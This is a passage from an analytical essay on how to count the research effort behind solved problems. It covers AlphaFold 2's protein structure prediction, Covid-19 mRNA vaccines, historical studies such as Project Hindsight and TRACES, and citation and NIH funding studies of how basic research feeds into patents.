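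Almost all of the difference between 900 and 28,000 comes from counting unsuccessful or unused work in the neighbouring fields. The larger figure is more consistent for a forecast, because a forecaster cannot know in advance which 3,000 pages will matter.

### Protein structure prediction

Predicting a protein's shape is a separate problem from explaining how its chain of amino acids folds into that shape, often within a fraction of a second. AlphaFold 2 predicts the finished structure without simulating the steps of folding, so it leaves most of the second problem unsolved. The tally below therefore covers only structure prediction.

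The main test of structure prediction is CASP, a competition held every two years since 1994. Its organisers give entrants the sequences of proteins whose structures laboratories have measured but not yet published. At CASP14 in 2020, AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4 out of 100 on the competition's main measure, which reflects how much of the predicted chain lies close to its measured position. The organisers regard a score of about 90 as comparable to laboratory measurement. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans, Pritzel and colleagues, 2021) reports a median backbone error of 0.96 ångströms, which is less than the width of a carbon atom (about 1.4 ångströms). The next best entry had a median error of 2.8 ångströms.

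The designers relied on several inputs from outside DeepMind. One was the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of measured structures, which opened in 1971 with seven entries and held about 170,000 by 2020. They also used databases of protein sequences. One grouped about 2.2 billion sequences into families, and many of the sequences came from surveys of microbes in soil and seawater.

Sequences are useful because related proteins in different species tend to keep the same shape. When two positions in a chain touch, a mutation at one often goes with a compensating mutation at the other. Researchers had spent years developing statistical methods to detect such pairs, many of them to predict structures. This work is directed effort, although none of it took place at DeepMind.

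AlphaFold 2 relied on computing methods and hardware developed for other purposes. It uses attention, a technique that lets a neural network learn which parts of its input are relevant to one another. In 2017, Google researchers had built a new kind of network around attention to translate between languages. Training AlphaFold 2 took about 11 days on 128 cores of Google's accelerator chips, which the company had designed to run neural networks for its own products.

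### What removing a component measures

Jumper and colleagues also ran ablation tests, in which they removed or simplified one part of the system, retrained it and compared its accuracy with the full version's. This let them measure the part's but-for contribution, which historians can only guess at, while holding the training data, the hardware and the rest of the design fixed.

Removing a single part usually reduced accuracy only modestly. The largest loss came from removing two parts together: a form of attention designed for three-dimensional positions, and a procedure that feeds the system's output back in for further refinement. Removing either one alone did much less harm, apparently because each could make up for much of what the other did. Like the two microscopes in the earlier example, each therefore has a small but-for contribution even though the system needs at least one of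 them.

These results don't measure what each research field contributed. In one test, the researchers removed templates, which are known structures of related proteins that the system can consult while making a prediction. Accuracy fell only slightly. But the system had already learned from the Protein Data Bank during training, so the test gives almost no evidence of what would have happened without the archive.

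The replacements also came from the same fields. When the researchers removed their most specialised attention layers, they substituted a simpler kind of attention that machine-learning researchers had already published, so the test shows what the specialised version added over the simpler one. Without research on attention, neither version would have existed, and people might have spent the time developing something else. An ablation cannot capture either effect, because the person running it already has the finished system and knows what every other part should look like.

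The paper does include one result on the value of an outside data source. Accuracy dropped sharply when the databases held fewer than about 30 related sequences for a protein, but having more than about 100 added little. Most of the sequencing work was therefore unnecessary for predicting a protein with thousands of known relatives, while more sequencing would have helped a lot for one with 20. An average share for the whole database would hide this difference.

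### A tally for protein structure prediction

If 100 research groups, each with the equivalent of three people, worked on structure prediction from the first CASP in 1994 until 2020, they put in about 8,000 person-years of directed effort. DeepMind's team probably accounts for no more than 100 of those.

The Research Collaboratory for Structural Bioinformatics, the American organisation that helps to run the Protein Data Bank, has estimated that replacing a structure would cost about $100,000 on average at modern prices. For 170,000 structures this comes to $17 billion, or 85,000 person-years. The first structures took far more work, since John Kendrew and Max Perutz each spent many years on a single protein.

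Counting the archive in full brings the total to about 93,000 person-years. If structure prediction is one of 20 equally important uses of the archive, its share is 4,250 person-years and the total is about 12,000. Both totals leave out sequencing, neural networks and chips, because a full count of that work would be much harder to put limits on.

Additional directed effort also could not easily have replaced the archive. In 1994 the archive held only a few thousand structures, and a group that hired ten more programmers would still have had only those to learn from. This fits the multiplicative model better than the additive one, because the growing archive made each later year of work on prediction more productive.

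### Covid-19 vaccines

Nobody could design a vaccine against the virus that causes Covid-19 before Chinese scientists published its genome in January 2020. Britain authorised Pfizer and BioNTech's vaccine on 2 December that year, and the United States authorised Moderna's on 18 December. Both are mRNA vaccines, which carry genetic instructions for the spike protein on the surface of the virus. The body's cells use these instructions to make the protein, and the immune system learns to recognise it.

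The speed was possible because researchers had already solved the main technical problems. In 1990 a team led by Jon Wolff showed that mRNA injected into mice could make their muscles produce a chosen protein. But the body treats foreign RNA as a sign of infection, and the resulting inflammation made mRNA hard to use as a medicine. Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman found in 2005 that changing one of RNA's building blocks largely prevents this reaction. Neither was working on coronaviruses. Karikó hoped to treat diseases such as stroke, and Weissman wanted a vaccine against HIV.

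RNA also breaks down quickly and doesn't easily enter cells. Both vaccines protect it inside lipid nanoparticles, tiny droplets of fat. Companies had developed these droplets to deliver a different kind of RNA drug, and regulators approved the first such drug in 2018, for a hereditary nerve disease.

The design of the spike protein came from research on related viruses. The spike changes shape when the virus infects a cell, and the immune system needs to be exposed to the original shape. In 2017 a group that included Jason McLellan and Barney Graham reported that two small substitutions would hold the spike of the MERS coronavirus in that shape. The idea came partly from earlier work on a common childhood virus. Pfizer, BioNTech and Moderna used the same two substitutions.

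Whether earlier coronavirus research counts as directed effort depends on how the forecaster defines the target. Work on SARS since 2003 and on MERS since 2012 counts if the target was a vaccine against dangerous coronaviruses. If the target was a COVID-19 vaccine specifically, there was no directed effort before 2020.

### What the earlier vaccine research cost

*US public investment in development of mRNA covid-19 vaccines* (Lalani, Nagar, Sarpatwari and colleagues, 2023) identifies $337 million in American government grants and contracts from 1985 to 2019 that directly supported the vaccines' key technologies. From the start of the pandemic to March 2022, the government spent a further $2.2 billion on clinical trials and $108 million on manufacturing and science. It also spent $29.2 billion buying vaccines, which isn't research, though the promise of those purchases encouraged companies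 to move quickly.

Kiszewski, Cleary, Jackson and colleagues (2021), in *NIH funding for vaccine readiness before the COVID-19 pandemic*, counted research much more broadly. They added up US National Institutes of Health funding for published research on ten technologies behind the candidate vaccines of mid-2020. The total for 2000 to 2019 was $17.2 billion, about 50 times the narrower figure.

At $200,000 per person-year, spending on trials, manufacturing and science during the pandemic equals about 11,500 person-years of directed effort. Adding the $337 million brings this to about 13,200, and adding the $17.2 billion instead brings it to about 97,500. These totals omit private investment and funding from other governments, including Germany's, which supported BioNTech.

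The forecasting formula works badly in this case. If a forecaster in January 2020 had counted only work on the new virus, past effort would have been zero, and the chance of success cannot be calculated from zero past effort. If the forecaster had instead counted the narrow set of earlier grants, correctly expected 11,500 more person-years, and set the upper bound at 200 times past effort, as in the invented example, the chance of success would have been 39%. With the broad set of grants, it would have been about 2%. The broad count makes the coming effort look like a small addition to a large body of unsuccessful work, even though the earlier research had made a Covid-19 vaccine easier to develop.

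Cotton-Barratt himself wrote the comment mentioned earlier, which treats the Covid-19 vaccine as an exception to logarithmic returns. He adds that a small early investment is sometimes worthwhile because it attracts later funding, which can restore something close to logarithmic returns on average. This reason did not apply to the vaccine, because much larger sums were certain to follow whatever the results of the early work.

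His comment concerns both finding a vaccine and distributing it. The cost of factories and deliveries is fairly predictable. Finding the vaccine was closer to the kind of problem his model describes, but by 2020 scientists had good reason to think it was tractable too. They had a known target on the virus and several ways of presenting it to the immune system.

Those alternatives limit the but-for contribution of mRNA research. Britain authorised a vaccine from Oxford University and AstraZeneca on 30 December 2020. It carried the spike's genetic code in a modified chimpanzee virus and used neither mRNA nor the two substitutions. China approved a vaccine made from killed virus, a much older technique, at about the same time. Without mRNA, the world would probably still have had a vaccine within about a year of the genome's publication, but it would have lacked the most effective ones. The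 two mRNA vaccines prevented about 95% of symptomatic cases in their first large trials, compared with about 70% for the Oxford vaccine.

The German company CureVac unintentionally ran something close to an ablation. Its vaccine used mRNA without the change that Karikó and Weissman had discovered, and prevented only 48% of cases in a large trial in 2021. But CureVac also used a lower dose than its rivals and faced newer variants of the virus, so the missing change may explain only part of the difference between its results and theirs.

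### The selection problem

On these assumptions, the broadest tally is about 40 times the directed effort for Fermat's Last Theorem, 12 times for protein structure prediction and 8 times for the Covid-19 vaccines. The ratios would change a lot under other assumptions, and the protein figure covers only one of several outside inputs. If the ratios do differ by about a factor of five, using the directed effort behind one of these problems to estimate the difficulty of another could be misleading.

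The three cases cannot show how often outside work leads to a solution, because all three are famous successes. If researchers borrowed heavily from other fields on 100 hard problems and solved only five, someone who studied just those five would find heavy borrowing every time. That person might conclude that borrowing made the difference, even though researchers borrowed just as much on the 95 they didn't solve.

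Working backwards from a solution also makes useful research easier to recognise than it was at the time. Darmon and his co-authors wrote that Mazur's papers had started the chain of ideas behind Wiles's proof, although nobody realised this when the papers appeared. A forecaster in 1978 would have had no good reason to pick Mazur's papers over hundreds of others in number theory.

Some outside work that looked more promising contributed nothing to the solution. In 1983 Gerd Faltings proved a general theorem about curves, which implies that for each exponent above 3, Fermat's equation has at most finitely many solutions, not counting multiples of the same solution. Others used his result to rule out solutions for the great majority of exponents. It was the most dramatic progress on the problem in decades, but McLarty notes that the eventual proof does not use it.

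For decades, scientists tried to work out how proteins fold by simulating the forces between their atoms, sometimes on specially built supercomputers. AlphaFold 2 uses a physical model of this kind only to tidy up its finished predictions, and Jumper and colleagues found that this step did not improve accuracy on their main measures. The simulations may still help explain how folding happens, but a tally of the work behind structure prediction should not count them in full, because the solution barely used them.

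Vaccine research offers a closer approximation to a controlled comparison. Scientists have looked for an HIV vaccine since the 1980s, with most of the same tools and far more directed effort than coronavirus vaccines had received before 2020. Johnson & Johnson used the same carrier virus, Ad26, in its Covid-19 and HIV vaccines. The United States authorised the Covid-19 vaccine in February 2021. The company ended a large trial of the HIV vaccine that August because it gave too little protection, and stopped a second in January 2023. The shared carrier did not remove the difficulties posed by HIV, which mutates quickly, hides its vulnerable parts and inserts itself into the cells it infects.

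## Expert panels that traced innovations to their sources

Three case histories cannot show how much outside work a typical solution uses. In the 1960s and 1970s, several groups of experts in the United States looked for a more general answer by tracing sets of finished innovations back to the research behind them and sorting that research by type. The share they assigned to research with no practical aim ranged from almost nothing to about 70%.

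### Two studies with opposite answers

The US Department of Defense set up Project Hindsight in 1965 to learn what its weapons had gained from its research spending. Teams of the department's scientists and engineers studied 20 pieces of military equipment, including Minuteman missiles, naval mines, a howitzer and a transport aircraft. They usually compared each one with the equipment it replaced and looked for science or technology the older version had not used. They asked the developers where each advance had come from, interviewed the people the developers named, and continued until they reached whoever had the original idea.

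The teams counted "events", each a new idea together with the work of testing whether it was feasible. The project's final report, *Project HINDSIGHT* (1969), from the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, covers 710 events. The teams classed 91% as technology and 9% as science. Only 0.2%, or one or two events, came from "undirected" science, meaning research intended to extend knowledge rather than to solve a problem somebody had set.

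Hindsight's teams classified research as "directed" if it responded to any practical problem, even one unrelated to the weapon they were studying. Much of this directed research was therefore adjacent effort for that weapon.

An interim version of the findings alarmed supporters of basic research in 1966. The National Science Foundation (NSF), the US agency that funds much of the country's basic research, commissioned its own study from the Illinois Institute of Technology, *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968). Its teams traced civilian innovations, such as the contraceptive pill and the video recorder, back from their introduction, with no fixed limit on how far back they went. They classed about 70% of the events they found as non-mission research, done to gain understanding without special regard for its use.

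The TRACES teams also recorded when the events happened. Scientists had completed 30% of the non-mission events behind an innovation 30 years before it appeared, 70% by 20 years before and 85% by 10 years before. Mission-oriented research, which aims at a specific application, came later, with 22% of events completed by 30 years before, 38% by 20 years and 62% by 10 years.

### How much the time limit explains

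Critics of Hindsight blamed its findings on its time limit. The teams traced most technology back only to about 1945, though they accepted some scientific events from as early as 1935. For many of the weapons, this limit was shorter than the 20 years people usually cite. The Bullpup missile, for example, went into production in early 1958, only 13 years after 1945. The teams themselves found that some undirected research had taken 20 years or more to reach a weapon.

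The timing figures from TRACES give a rough idea of the effect of such a limit. Of every 100 events, about 70 were non-mission research, and 21 of those fell within the last 20 years. If the other 30 events had the same timing as mission-oriented research, about 19 of them also fell within that period. The table repeats this calculation for other limits.

| Events counted | Events remaining, per 100 | Non-mission share |
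|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 70% |
| Last 30 years | 72 | 68% |
| Last 20 years | 40 | 53% |
| Last 10 years | 22 | 48% |

A 20-year limit would discard 60% of the events and cut the non-mission share from 70% to 53%. The real drop would probably be larger, because the other 30 events include some development work, which tends to come last. But even if all 30 fell within the limit, the non-mission share would be 41%. Hindsight's figure was 0.2%, or 9% with all science included, so the time limit can explain only part of the disagreement.

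In 2019, defenders of the limit argued that Hindsight's own data support it. Events become rarer going back more than about five years before work on a weapon began. The defenders said that if the limit had cut off many earlier events, the count should have risen towards the cut-off date, but it fell.

This is reasonable evidence about engineering advances but weaker evidence about science. Technology made up 91% of the events, so the overall pattern is a poor guide to the few scientific events, which TRACES suggests come earliest. The method also made old events harder to find. Teams depended on interviews and found more events when the people involved were easy to reach. If the older weapon already used a cruder form of a technology, the teams traced it back only to the older weapon's development.

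The same defenders accept that a 1960s study that looked back 50 years would have included early work on engines and aircraft design, and would probably have shown a large role for science. But they expect that a 2014 study that looked back 50 years would have matched Hindsight's results, because by then engineers were mostly refining existing systems. They did not test this prediction.

Removing the limit brings back the problem of where to stop counting. Hindsight's teams traced fewer than 16% of the technology events to science done after 1935. The rest applied nineteenth-century theory, came from trial and measurement, or needed no scientific explanation. A team with no limit would have to decide whether to count James Clerk Maxwell's 1860s work on electromagnetism towards every radar set. A forecaster should use the same cut-off for the target problem as for the solved problems used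 to set the upper bound.

### Upgrades, definitions and sponsors

The two studies also covered different kinds of innovation. Most of the weapons in Hindsight were improved versions of existing ones, and the teams counted only what was new. The count of about 50 advances from Minuteman I to Minuteman II therefore left out the science that had made Minuteman I possible. TRACES covered newer kinds of product and followed them only up to their introduction, so it left out most of the later engineering that Hindsight was designed to find. Each study's result could be right for the kind of innovation it covered.

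This difference also applies to research problems. Making a working method 10% better is likely to take many small contributions from people who know the application well, as in Hindsight. TRACES is more relevant to estimating the effort needed for a first solution.

The studies' definitions also mattered. Hindsight defined an event as an idea and a test of its feasibility, which suits inventions better than discoveries, so a measurement or theorem that engineers relied on years later might not qualify. TRACES allowed such work but may have defined mission-oriented research too narrowly. The research had to serve "a specific application concept", so a strict reader could class a general study of semiconductors as non-mission research even if an electronics company had paid for it.

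The undirected share depended heavily on how Hindsight's teams classified the transistor. They found eight important events in its history and classed them all as directed research because the work took place at Bell Telephone Laboratories, which had practical aims. Classing them as undirected would have raised the undirected share more than sixfold, from the published 0.2% to about 1.3%, though it would still have been small.

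The studies' main categories don't match the division between directed and adjacent effort. The Hindsight report's breakdown of motives comes closer, because it separates work on weapons already in development from work on planned weapons and on general-purpose technology. The share of the 710 events that counts as adjacent varies widely depending on which of these kinds of work are included.

| What counts as adjacent | Share of events |
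|---|---|
| Undirected science | 0.2% |
| All science | 9% |
| All work with no particular weapon system in view | 39% |
| All work except that on a system already in engineering development | 80% |

Even the 39% may be too low for any one weapon, because some of the remaining work was for a different weapon. The Air Force's Navaho missile never entered service, but later missiles used guidance systems, airborne computers and rocket engines developed for it. This directed effort for Navaho was adjacent effort for Minuteman.

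The people sorting the events had a lot of discretion. Hindsight's teams worked from common definitions, and the project's director, Colonel Raymond Isenson, checked their results, but he still thought another independent reviewer would have chosen a somewhat different set of events. Each TRACES team classified its own innovation, using less detailed rules.

Each sponsor also had an interest in the outcome. The NSF existed largely to fund non-mission research, so a finding that such research rarely mattered would have weakened its case for funding. The Defense Department had to justify its research budget to people who thought it could rely on other agencies' work. Hindsight's teams found that the department had directly funded 85% of the events, although it had paid for only about 60% of the relevant American research.

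The Defense Department had conflicting interests, since it also funded undirected science and the 0.2% figure was awkward for that part of its budget. After the NSF and another government office raised concerns about a draft of the interim report, the department removed a statement that recent undirected research had contributed very little. The new version said that science had contributed most when it was oriented towards a goal. Sponsors therefore influenced how the report presented the results, but this is not evidence that anyone altered the counts.

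### Key articles in medicine

In 1976 Julius Comroe and Robert Dripps published a similar exercise for medicine in *Science*. They identified the earlier research articles that had been essential to major advances in treating heart and lung disease. They judged that 41% of these articles were not clinically oriented when the researchers did the work, and that 62% reported basic research.

The two percentages measure different things. At least 21% of the key articles must have reported basic research with a clinical aim, such as a study of how a healthy lung works by someone hoping to treat a diseased one. The 41% figure is more relevant to an effort tally because it concerns the purpose of the work. It would still be too low for a single treatment, since a clinically oriented study of one disease can help with another.

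Supporters of basic research often cited the study, but critics objected to its methods. Smith (1987), in *Comroe and Dripps revisited*, called it "unscientific" and wanted bigger and better studies to follow. Grant, Green and Mason (2003), in *From Bedside to Bench*, responded by trying to repeat the method on neonatal intensive care. They concluded that the study, as Comroe and Dripps had reported it, was "not repeatable, reliable or valid". Times Higher Education's *Key basic research study proves fatally ambiguous* (2003) reported that it was unclear whose opinions Comroe and Dripps had surveyed, how they had assessed the advances and what made an article "key".

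Grant and colleagues then designed their own method. They picked five of the most important advances in the field using a Delphi survey, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their views. They traced the research behind each advance back about 17 years, using publication databases instead of experts' memories. Between 2% and 21% of that research was basic, depending on the advance.

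These figures are far below 62%, but they do not show that Comroe and Dripps were wrong about heart and lung medicine. The field and the method were both different, and 17 years is short by the standards of TRACES. Grant and colleagues also warned against making too much of their results. Their criticism of the original method is stronger, because other researchers cannot check the 41% or the 62% without a procedure they can follow.

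In a pilot study, the same researchers started with 29 diabetes papers from 1981 and traced their later influence. They counted citations, asked experts to rate the papers and interviewed four leading scientists. Times Higher Education reported that each technique gave different results. Starting from the research instead of the innovation avoids one weakness of the three older studies, which looked only at successes.

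### Counting events and counting effort

These percentages count events or articles, which vary widely in size, so they don't measure adjacent research's share of the total effort. About 18% of Hindsight's events cost less than $10,000 in the dollars of the time, while 4% cost more than $1 million. If each event is assigned the midpoint of its cost range in the Hindsight report, or $1 million if it is in the most expensive group, the cheaper half of the events accounts for about 7% of the total cost and the most expensive 4% for more than a quarter.

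Suppose a panel finds that 70% of the events behind a solution were adjacent. If those events took as much work on average as the others, they also make up 70% of the traced effort. Their share falls to 19% if they took a tenth as much work on average, and rises to 96% if they took ten times as much.

Isenson gave every event equal weight because each advance depended on the rest. A transistor, he pointed out, would have been little use in a missile's guidance computer if the other parts had still been large and unreliable. Equal shares, which the Shapley value would also give here, are a defensible way to divide credit within one weapon, but they don't measure how much work each advance took. Isenson also accepted that equal weighting fails across several weapons, because an advance that serves many of them is worth more than one that serves only one. More than 80% of the events had found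 a use in more than one weapon system, so adding together full tallies for each system would double-count much of the work.

Some outside work also contributes to a project without showing up as an event that can be counted. About 92% of the contributors Hindsight's teams identified had degrees in science or engineering. Isenson suggested that much of the benefit of undirected research comes through university teaching, and that engineers also absorb older results from handbooks. He doubted that anyone without knowledge of quantum physics could have invented the transistor, however much they wanted a smaller amplifier.

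The count also leaves out failed work, which a forecaster needs most. On the same cost assumptions, the 710 events cost about $100 million. The Defense Department spent roughly $10 billion on research in science and technology between 1945 and 1963, about 100 times as much. Part of the difference is research for weapons outside the sample, and part is useful work that the teams did not have time to trace. They estimated that they had found only a third to a half of the events behind the 20 systems. The rest includes all the ideas that did not work. A tally of successful events would omit these failures from both directed and adjacent research, and would make the weapons look far easier to develop than they were.

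## Citation links and funding studies

Expert panels could trace only a few dozen innovations, and most panels relied on people's memories. Citation databases let researchers follow links between millions of papers and patents. They also let researchers start from the research instead of the finished product, so the count includes work that nobody used.

### How far papers are from patents

In *The Dual Frontier* (2017), Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones linked 4.8 million American patents to 32 million research papers and measured the distance between them in citation steps. If a patent cites a paper directly, both have a distance of one. A patent that cites no paper, but cites a patent with a distance of one, has a distance of two. Likewise, a paper that no patent cites has a distance of two if a paper with a distance of one cites it.

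About 80% of papers with at least one citation linked forward to a patent through a chain of citations, and 61% of patents linked back to a paper. Mathematics was the field farthest from patents, at an average of 4.97 steps.

The 80% figure shows only that a chain of citations exists, and long chains reach almost everything. If each paper is cited by ten later papers, with no overlap, then a paper has links to 10,000 others after four steps. If a patent cites any one of those, the original paper counts as connected. Giving full weight to every linked paper would therefore come close to counting all of science.

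A forecaster could instead reduce a paper's weight with each citation step between it and a patent. If each extra step halves the weight, a paper at distance five counts for 1/16 as much as one that a patent cites directly. If each extra step cuts the weight to a fifth, the paper counts for 1/625 as much. The citation data give no reason to prefer either rate, and for a field as remote as mathematics the choice changes the count by a factor of about 40.

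Counting citation links also understates how useful recent work in remote fields will turn out to be. The average gap between paper and patent grew with distance, from about 7 years to about 20, so a count made in 2026 would miss many of the links that mathematics papers from the 2010s will eventually have.

Ahmadpoor and Jones also warn that a citation marks earlier work as relevant to an invention, not as necessary for it. Applicants cite papers partly for legal reasons, because a patented invention has to be new. An inventor may cite a paper they found after finishing the work and leave out a textbook method they used every day.

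Each patent also counts once in these figures, whatever it is worth. *Standing on the shoulders of science* (Krieger, 2024) uses the same distance measure to estimate how much closeness to science adds to a patent's value for its owner.

### Following grants forward

Li, Azoulay and Sampat (2017) followed 365,380 grants that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) awarded between 1980 and 2007. Of these grants, 8.4% were directly acknowledged in patents, usually because the funded scientists' own universities had applied for the patents, and 31% produced research cited in private companies' patents. Some grants are in both groups.

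Links to marketed drugs were much rarer. Fewer than 1% of grants were acknowledged in a patent on an approved drug, and 5% produced a paper that such a patent cites.

About 69% of grants had no direct link to a private patent. If all grants were the same size, a tally of only the cited ones would have to be about three times larger to cover every grant. Some of the 69% must have contributed in ways the method cannot detect, such as by training scientists who moved to industry or producing papers that influenced other papers. Some of the cited 31% probably contributed nothing, since patent applicants sometimes cite more than they need to.

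In the same data, a grant's subject made only a small difference to its later use. The researchers used software to match each grant's abstract to a standard medical vocabulary, and called the grant disease-oriented if it matched at least one disease, as half did. Private patents cited research from 35% of the disease-oriented grants and 30% of the others. The differences were also small between studies of patients and other studies, and between projects the NIH had requested and those that scientists had proposed themselves.

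This test is cruder than asking scientists about their aims, because someone who studies yeast in the hope of understanding cancer may not mention cancer in the abstract. But other researchers can rerun it, which they could not do with Comroe and Dripps's study of key medical articles. If the classification is roughly right, a counting rule that excluded research not aimed at a disease would leave out a lot of work that was nearly as likely as disease-focused research to contribute to an invention.

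### Dividing research on a drug target

Most drugs act on a particular molecule in the body, usually a protein, called the drug's target. Several drugs may share a target, so research on that target is a shared input. In *Comparison of Research Spending on New Drug Approvals* (2023), Galkina Cleary, Jackson and colleagues calculated NIH spending per drug both with and without dividing the cost of this research among the drugs that use it.

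The researchers began with the 356 drugs that American regulators approved from 2010 to 2019, excluding vaccines and a few other categories. They searched a database of medical papers for the name of each drug and the name of its target. Papers that mentioned the drug counted as applied research, and papers that mentioned only the target counted as basic research. They then matched the papers to NIH grants and added up the grant money for the relevant years. The total was $187 billion, 83% of it for basic research on targets.

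An earlier catalogue listed 1,467 comparable drugs acting on 515 targets, or 2.85 drugs per target. Dividing the cost of target research by 2.85 cuts the cost per drug by more than half.

| NIH spending per drug ($ million) | Target research in full | Target research divided by 2.85 |
|---|---|---|
| Research on the target | 1,344.6 | 471.8 |
| Research on the drug itself | 51.8 | 51.8 |
| Trials of drugs that failed | 75.4 | 75.4 |
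| Total | 1,471.8 | 599.0 |

At $200,000 per person-year, the totals are about 7,400 and 3,000 person-years.

The lower total, $599 million, is an average that describes few actual drugs. The researchers stopped counting target research when regulators approved the first drug for that target, so all the target research in the table precedes that drug. The full $1,471.8 million is therefore the better guide to how much public research precedes a first success. The second drug for the same target adds only about $127 million of NIH spending, because the target research already exists. A forecaster who used $599 million for both would underestimate the difficulty of first drugs and overestimate that of later ones.

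Because this is an equal split, the result also depends on how many drugs share a target. If companies eventually developed twice as many drugs for each target, the cost per drug would fall to $363 million.

The amount of research also varied widely between targets. The standard deviation, a measure of spread, was $1,433 million, which is larger than the average, even after Galkina Cleary and colleagues had dropped the most expensive 5% of targets. They dropped these because some searches had picked up papers that had little to do with the target.

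General-purpose tools are mostly missing from the figures. A paper on a better microscope or a faster way to read DNA rarely mentions the drug targets it later helps researchers study, so the searches would not find it. The study also divides target research only among drugs, even though the same research may help doctors diagnose a disease.

Spending by charities, companies and other governments is missing too. Galkina Cleary and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that companies spent about $1.5 billion per approved drug. With that added to both totals, dividing the cost of target research lowers the cost per drug by about 29%, compared with 59% for NIH spending alone. The effect of a counting rule therefore depends on how much of the total is shared.

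Some of the study's other figures add interest to past spending, which at 3% a year raises the $599 million to $711 million. This is a reasonable way to compare public and private investments, but it would distort a tally of effort, because the interest that money could have earned since 1995 doesn't add to the laboratory work done that year.

### A natural experiment with grant money

Citations and spending totals can't show what would have happened without the public money. A company might have paid for the same research itself. The NIH also tends to fund promising subjects, where patents might have increased anyway.

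Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2019), in *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, got around this by using a quirk in how the NIH awards grants. A panel of scientists in one specialty, such as cell signalling, scores each application and ranks it against the panel's others. An institute responsible for one disease area, such as the National Cancer Institute, then gathers the applications on that disease from every panel. It orders them by their within-panel ranks and funds them from the top until its budget runs out.

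An application's rank depends partly on the applications it competes against, including those on other diseases. Close to the cut-off, the outcome is therefore largely luck, and two equally good cancer proposals can fall on opposite sides because one faced stronger competitors.

The paper explains the method with an invented example. Two areas of cancer research, cell signalling and tumour physiology, each have five applications near the cut-off. The applications have the same average scores, and each is for $2 million. If luck decided the outcome, each area would on average win funding for half of its applications, or $5 million. The institute funds two applications in cell signalling and three in tumour physiology, so cell signalling gets $1 million less than expected and tumour physiology gets $1 million more. The researchers call this difference windfall funding.

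They then calculated the windfalls for real research areas, using the 25 applications on either side of each cut-off, and tested whether areas with larger windfalls later had more patents. They adjusted for the number of applications near the cut-off and for their scores. The data covered 153,076 grants from 1980 to 2005 and patents up to 2012.

Two checks support the claim that the windfalls were random. An area's windfall in one year did not predict its funding in the years before or after. Among funded grants close to the cut-off, better-ranked grants did not produce noticeably more papers or patents.

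An extra $10 million in NIH funding for a research area led to about 2.7 more private-sector patents, or one for every two to three grants. This count includes patents that cite similar research, even if they cite nothing the NIH paid for. If public money had only replaced private money, the total would not have risen.

The estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 1.4 and a 95% confidence interval from about zero to 5.3 patents. A simpler comparison that doesn't use the windfalls gives a more precise estimate of 3.6 patents, but it assumes that the researchers' other adjustments fully account for the NIH's preference for promising subjects.

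The result measures the effect of a little more funding, which is lower than the average number of patents per dollar. An average research area received about $41 million and had links to about 25 patents, or roughly 6 for every $10 million. Dividing patents by spending would therefore predict more than twice the gain that the windfalls produced. Part of the difference comes from patents that companies would have obtained anyway. The last grants funded may also contribute less than the first.

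### Benefits outside the funded disease

Azoulay and colleagues also estimated how often money for one disease led to patents on another. They assigned each patent to the NIH institute that had funded the most papers it cited. An extra $10 million produced about 1.4 patents in the funded disease area and 2.2 in other areas. They concluded that more than half of the benefit arose outside the funded area.

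"About half" may be a safer reading. The two estimates are imprecise, and they are not exact shares of one total, because they add up to 3.6 while the overall figure is 2.7. The simpler comparison also reverses their order, with 2.7 patents inside the funded area and 2.3 outside it.

This figure measures how much of a field's output goes to other fields, so a forecaster cannot use it directly as the share of adjacent effort to count. For that, the forecaster needs to know how much of a field's progress comes from other fields, which can be a very different amount when the fields differ in size.

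Suppose research on a common disease receives $900 million and research on a rare one receives $100 million. Each dollar is equally productive, and half of each field's results help only its own disease while the rest help only the other. The rare disease then gets $450 million worth of useful research from outside and $50 million worth from its own field, so 90% of its progress comes from outside. For the common disease the outside share is only 10%, even though both fields contribute the same fraction of their results to the other disease.

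The study also shows how much a total can depend on how credit is divided. A patent often cites papers from several research areas. Azoulay and colleagues calculated their results once by dividing each patent's credit equally among those areas, and once by giving every area full credit. Equal division makes sense if the areas' contributions could replace one another, while full credit makes sense if the patent needed all of them, as under the but-for rule. The table shows both sets of results for patents that cite NIH-funded papers, using the simpler comparison without windfalls.

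| Patents that cite NIH-funded papers | Credit divided equally | Full credit to each area |
|---|---|---|
| Patents per research area | 12.8 | 101.7 |
| Extra patents per $10 million | 2.5 | 18.4 |
| Rise in patents when funding rises by 1% | 0.78% | 0.74% |

The number of patents differs between the two methods by a factor of seven or eight, but the percentage effect hardly changes. This fits the earlier point that multiplying every quantity by the same constant doesn't change a forecast. Either method would work for predicting how patents respond to funding, but the two would produce very different estimates of how much work went into a patent.

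The gap between shared and full credit grows when the links between patents and research are looser. About 44% of the life-science patents in the study cite NIH-funded research, while 84% cite research similar to it. With the looser definition, an extra $10 million in funding adds 3.2 patents if research areas share credit for each patent and 446 if each area gets full credit. The researchers set aside the larger number because a patent could be linked to hundreds of research areas under that definition and is unlikely to have needed them all.

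### Weights from a network of fields

A society that wants the fastest long-run progress has to decide how to divide its researchers among fields. Liu and Ma (2024), in *Innovation Networks and R&D Allocation*, built a model of this choice that takes account of how fields use each other's results. In their model, the flow of new innovation in field i is

nᵢ = ηᵢ × sᵢ × ∏ⱼ qⱼ^ωᵢⱼ

Here sᵢ is the number of researchers in the field, ηᵢ is how productive they are for reasons outside the model, and qⱼ is the stock of knowledge in field j. ∏ⱼ means the product over all fields. The exponent ωᵢⱼ measures how much field i depends on field j. If ωᵢⱼ is 0.4, 1% more knowledge in field j makes researchers in field i about 0.4% more productive. Each field's exponents add up to 1, and Liu and Ma call the full table of exponents the innovation network.

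This is a version of the multiplicative model, since a field with no researchers of its own produces nothing, no matter how much knowledge exists in other fields. The stock of knowledge in a field grows at the rate λ × ln(nᵢ/qᵢ), where nᵢ is new innovation, qᵢ is the existing stock, and λ is a constant. New innovation therefore has to rise with the stock to keep the growth rate constant.

A two-field example shows how the weights work. Suppose scientific instruments depend 90% on earlier work on instruments and 10% on medicine, while medicine depends 40% on instruments and 60% on earlier medicine. Let G be the gap between the two knowledge stocks, ln(q for instruments) − ln(q for medicine). The growth rates are then

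instruments: λ × [ln(ηs) − 0.1 × G]

medicine: λ × [ln(ηs) + 0.4 × G]

where η and s take each field's own values. A lead in instruments slows the growth of instruments a little and speeds up medicine a lot. Over time the gap settles at a size where both fields grow at the same rate.

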